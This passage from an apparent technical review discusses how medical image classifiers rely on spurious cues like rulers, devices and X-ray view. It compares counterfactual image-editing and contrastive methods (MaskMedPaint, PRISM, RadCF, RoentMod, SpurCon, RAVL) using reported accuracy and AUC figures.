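| Lesion erased: no lesion, bubbles | Absent | Present (wrong) | Absent | Present (wrong) | Absent |
| Background changed: lesion, no bubbles | Present | Absent (wrong) | Absent (wrong) | Present | Present |

All four rules fit the original images. If training adds only the erased images, a model can still learn to report disease only when it detects both a lesion and bubbles. If training adds only the images with changed backgrounds, the model can still report disease whenever it detects either one, so it would wrongly report disease in every healthy image with bubbles. Only the lesion rule classifies all four kinds of image correctly.

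The model used earlier to show the flaw in Theorem 2 gives a lesion on an unfamiliar background a 0.7% probability of disease. Including that image in the training set with the label "diseased" would add about 5.0 to the loss, while an erased image adds only 0.007. Training on even a few images with changed backgrounds would therefore heavily penalize this rule.

The third row doesn't require erasure, because adding bubbles to a healthy image produces the same combination. Changing the backgrounds of both healthy and diseased images can therefore produce every combination in the table. It also leaves traces of editing in both groups, so a model can't simply learn that edited images are normal.

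### MaskMedPaint

MaskMedPaint, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2024, redraws the background in the style of the hospital where the classifier will be used. It has three steps:

- Fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion on the labelled training images, with the diagnosis in the text prompt.
- Take about 100 unlabelled images from the target hospital, remove the lesions with LaMa, and teach the generator to associate the remaining backgrounds with a placeholder word.
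- Cover the lesion in each training image with a protective mask, and have the generator redraw everything else from a prompt that contains the diagnosis and the placeholder word.

The classifier then trains on the original and redrawn images together. In the skin experiment, all 228 malignant training images had a ruler and none of the 811 benign ones did. The researchers tested the classifier on 140 images with the same association and 140 with the reverse. Because the two sets are the same size, the average of their accuracies is the accuracy on a balanced test.

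| Training | Same association | Reversed association | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 14.6% | 53.8% |
| Lesion only, background masked out | 67.1% | 38.5% | 52.8% |
| MaskMedPaint | 74.6% | 34.4% | 54.5% |
| Real images with both associations, for reference | 62.8% | 74.2% | 68.5% |

MaskMedPaint more than doubled accuracy on the reversed images, to 34.4%, but that is still below the 50% expected by chance, so the classifier must still have relied on the ruler. Average accuracy rose by only 0.7 points because the classifier made more errors on the other set, which mostly offset the gain. There is little sign that it got better at recognising melanoma. Masking out the background worked about as well.

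The edits explain part of this. According to a classifier trained to detect rulers, MaskMedPaint added one to 39.3% of the benign images and removed it from 46.9% of the malignant ones. With one redrawn copy per original, rulers would still appear in about 77% of the malignant training images and 20% of the benign ones. The prompt may have contributed, because the generator had learned the word "malignant" from images that all contained rulers.

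In the chest experiment, Jin and colleagues trained on 1,408 X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested on NIH images. The average AUC over five labels rose from 0.490 to 0.546 on the NIH images, which is still close to guessing. On the Boston images, it fell slightly, from 0.714 to 0.706. A hospital's contrast settings affect the whole X-ray, including the region that MaskMedPaint leaves unchanged.

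Jin and colleagues recommend collecting real images where possible. In a test with bird photographs, 2,500 generated images helped about as much as 100 real ones from the target setting.

### Chest X-ray generators

PRISM edits chest X-rays from a text description and can remove devices or a disease separately. It needs a label for each finding and for the presence of devices, but no masks. When Kumar and colleagues added its edited images to a classifier's training set, accuracy on the same held-out images rose from 80% to 88% for pleural effusion, from 87% to 90% for cardiomegaly, from 91% to 92% for "no finding" and from 86% to 88% for devices.

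The gain for effusion is large, but it doesn't show that the classifier stopped using devices as a cue. The test images come from the same collection as the training images, so devices probably still predict effusion there. Kumar and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for patients with and without devices, and they leave tests on other kinds of data to future work.

Xing and colleagues directly measured reliance on a cue, in this case the X-ray view. Their 2026 generator, RadCF, needs labels for view, sex, age and effusion. They selected NIH X-rays so that, in the most skewed training set, 81.0% of the images taken from back to front showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of those taken from front to back. They then added copies with the view changed and the effusion label kept.

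| Training on the most skewed set | Answers that change with the view | AUC on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.3% | 0.703 |
| Rare combinations repeated | 46.8% | 0.734 |
| Copies with the view changed | 11.5% | 0.712 |

Training on the edited copies removed most of the classifier's dependence on the view. A classifier could pass the test just by getting used to one generator's edits, so Xing and colleagues used one version of RadCF for training and another for testing. The two versions have much in common, though, so this precaution may not be enough.

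The small change in AUC is more surprising. The real test images were probably much less skewed than the training set, because otherwise ranking them by view alone would have given an AUC of about 0.96. Relying less on the view should therefore have helped, but the AUC rose by only 0.009. That is far less than the variation between training runs, and the AUC stayed well below the 0.841 that ordinary training reached without the skew. Changing the view may have altered some of the effusions, which would make the labels on those copies wrong. The researchers' check of such edits did not rule this out.

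RadCF can also remove devices, but Xing and colleagues didn't train a classifier on those images.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) kept the patient's X-ray and added a disease to it. The researchers were concerned that classifiers use one disease as a cue for another, since sicker patients tend to have several. They compared a classifier trained on real and edited X-rays with an existing one trained on the same real collection. The new classifier's AUCs were 3% to 19% higher on that collection and on the one used to build the generator, and 1% to 11% higher on other collections for five of the six diseases. The two classifiers may also have differed in other details of their training.

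The edits also created a new shortcut. Each edited X-ray had only one added disease, so the classifier learned to underestimate the probability of a disease when another was present. A model can learn any association in the edited images, including unintended ones.

### Does the generator change the disease too?

Generators also learn from skewed collections, so a request to remove a chest drain may remove the pneumothorax too, just as pacemakers disappeared along with enlarged hearts. The edited image would then show no disease but still be labeled "present". Training on it would reward the model for reporting a lesion that isn't there, which is the error that erased images are meant to correct.

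Generators make unrequested changes. Two radiology readers examined 800 X-rays edited by RoentMod. For most conditions other than an enlarged heart, they saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images edited to add that condition. The figure was 92% for pulmonary oedema, which makes more medical sense because heart failure often causes both. The readers didn't see any unedited X-rays for comparison, so some of these findings may be false alarms.

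Using a classifier to guide the edits can make the problem worse. Kumar and colleagues show an example in which an older classifier-guided method, meant to remove an effusion, left the diseased area unchanged, but the classifier labeled the result healthy. They attribute this to the classifier associating effusion with a medical device. If the same classifier both guides and checks the edits, its bias can go unnoticed.

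Masks are the main safeguard, but Jin et al. and Pérez-García et al. both assume that the cue and the disease are mostly in different places. That is reasonable for a ruler beside a mole, but a chest drain can run through the pneumothorax it treats, and a scanner affects the look of the whole image. A mask around a tumour also doesn't protect signs of the tumour outside the mask, such as displaced tissue.

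It is hard to check with software whether an edit has preserved the signs of disease. After Xing and colleagues removed devices from X-rays in the BRAX dataset, their effusion classifier's output matched the original label 77.4% of the time. But the classifier's AUC was only 0.663 on unedited front-to-back BRAX images, so many of the mismatches could be classifier errors.

### Methods that make no new images

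SpurCon avoids this objection by using only real images. Nadir and colleagues keep the image encoder BiomedCLIP fixed and train a small network that transforms its features. The training is contrastive, pulling together the features of images with the same diagnosis and pushing apart those with different diagnoses. The pull is strongest between two images of the same patient with the same diagnosis when only one shows the cue, such as a device. Such a pair serves much the same purpose as an image and a copy with its background changed.

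The method needs a diagnosis label for every image, patient identifiers or something similar, and a cue that someone has already named. An expert labels 20 images with the cue and 20 without it, and the program labels the rest by comparing their features with each group's average.

*RAVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) finds the cue without anyone having to name it. It works with models similar to CLIP, which choose a label by measuring how well an image matches text. The method cuts images into regions, groups similar regions and finds the groups that contribute to wrong answers. It then fine-tunes the model to match the correct label's text with the other regions and not with the suspicious ones. It needs images with accompanying text and a separate set of images with class labels.

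The table gives average accuracy and accuracy in the worst group. For SpurCon, a group is one combination of diagnosis and cue.

| Test | Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, with devices as the cue | Ordinary | 63.9% | 35.6% |
| | Rare groups weighted more | 80.0% | 71.0% |
| | SpurCon | 80.7% | 73.0% |
| Skin lesions, with rulers as the cue | Ordinary | 98.2% | 0.0% |
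| | Rare groups weighted more | 74.8% | 58.6% |
| | SpurCon | 80.3% | 65.0% |
| Everyday photographs, various cues | Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.0% | 31.4% |
| | Fine-tuning with upsampling | 66.6% | 37.8% |
| | RAVL | 69.8% | 39.1% |

On chest X-rays, SpurCon raised worst-group accuracy by 37.4 points over ordinary training, but weighting the rare groups more heavily raised it by 35.4 points without contrastive training. SpurCon had a clearer advantage over weighting on skin lesions. We infer from the group sizes that the weighted classifier did worst on benign lesions with a ruler, labelling about 41% of them malignant, as we would expect if it still used the ruler.

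RAVL beat upsampling, which shows some training images more often, by 1.3 points on average in the worst group. The averages cover only the 192 tests in which more than six of RAVL's ten top-ranked regions contained the planted cue. The paper's headline improvement of 8.2% is relative, and corresponds to 3.1 points in the tests where RAVL identified the cue most accurately.

On medical images, Varma and colleagues tested only whether RAVL could find a cue. Using it, they found that PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, was 15.3 points more accurate on X-rays with cardiomegaly when metal clips from the patient's clothing were visible. They didn't report fine-tuning the model to correct this.

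### What about models that write diagnoses?

All the models trained in these studies choose from a fixed set of labels, and none is a VLM that describes an image and writes a diagnosis. CogAlign's training changes only the lesion. The control edits that Gurram and colleagues used to train MedScope-4B come closer to changing the background, but the filled patch matches its surroundings, so the image still appears to come from the same hospital and usually shows the same organ and instruments.

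Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) compared the two edits directly on everyday photographs in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned CLIP to classify objects, and also trained it to represent edited photographs as the original CLIP did. The edits covered either the object or its background with patches from another photograph. Average accuracy on five test sets of unusual images was 53.1% after training with the object covered and 52.6% with the background covered, compared with 44.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

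Most of that gain came from staying close to the original CLIP, which gave 51.3% accuracy without covering anything. Covering random patches gave 52.7%, so the choice of region made little difference. The replacement for the background mattered more. When Xiao and colleagues removed the background and left the gap empty, accuracy was only 51.1%. They argue that an empty background doesn't mislead a model that relies on context, so there is no error for training to correct. If the same holds in medicine, a VLM would learn less from a black border around a lesion than from a background that normally accompanies a different diagnosis.
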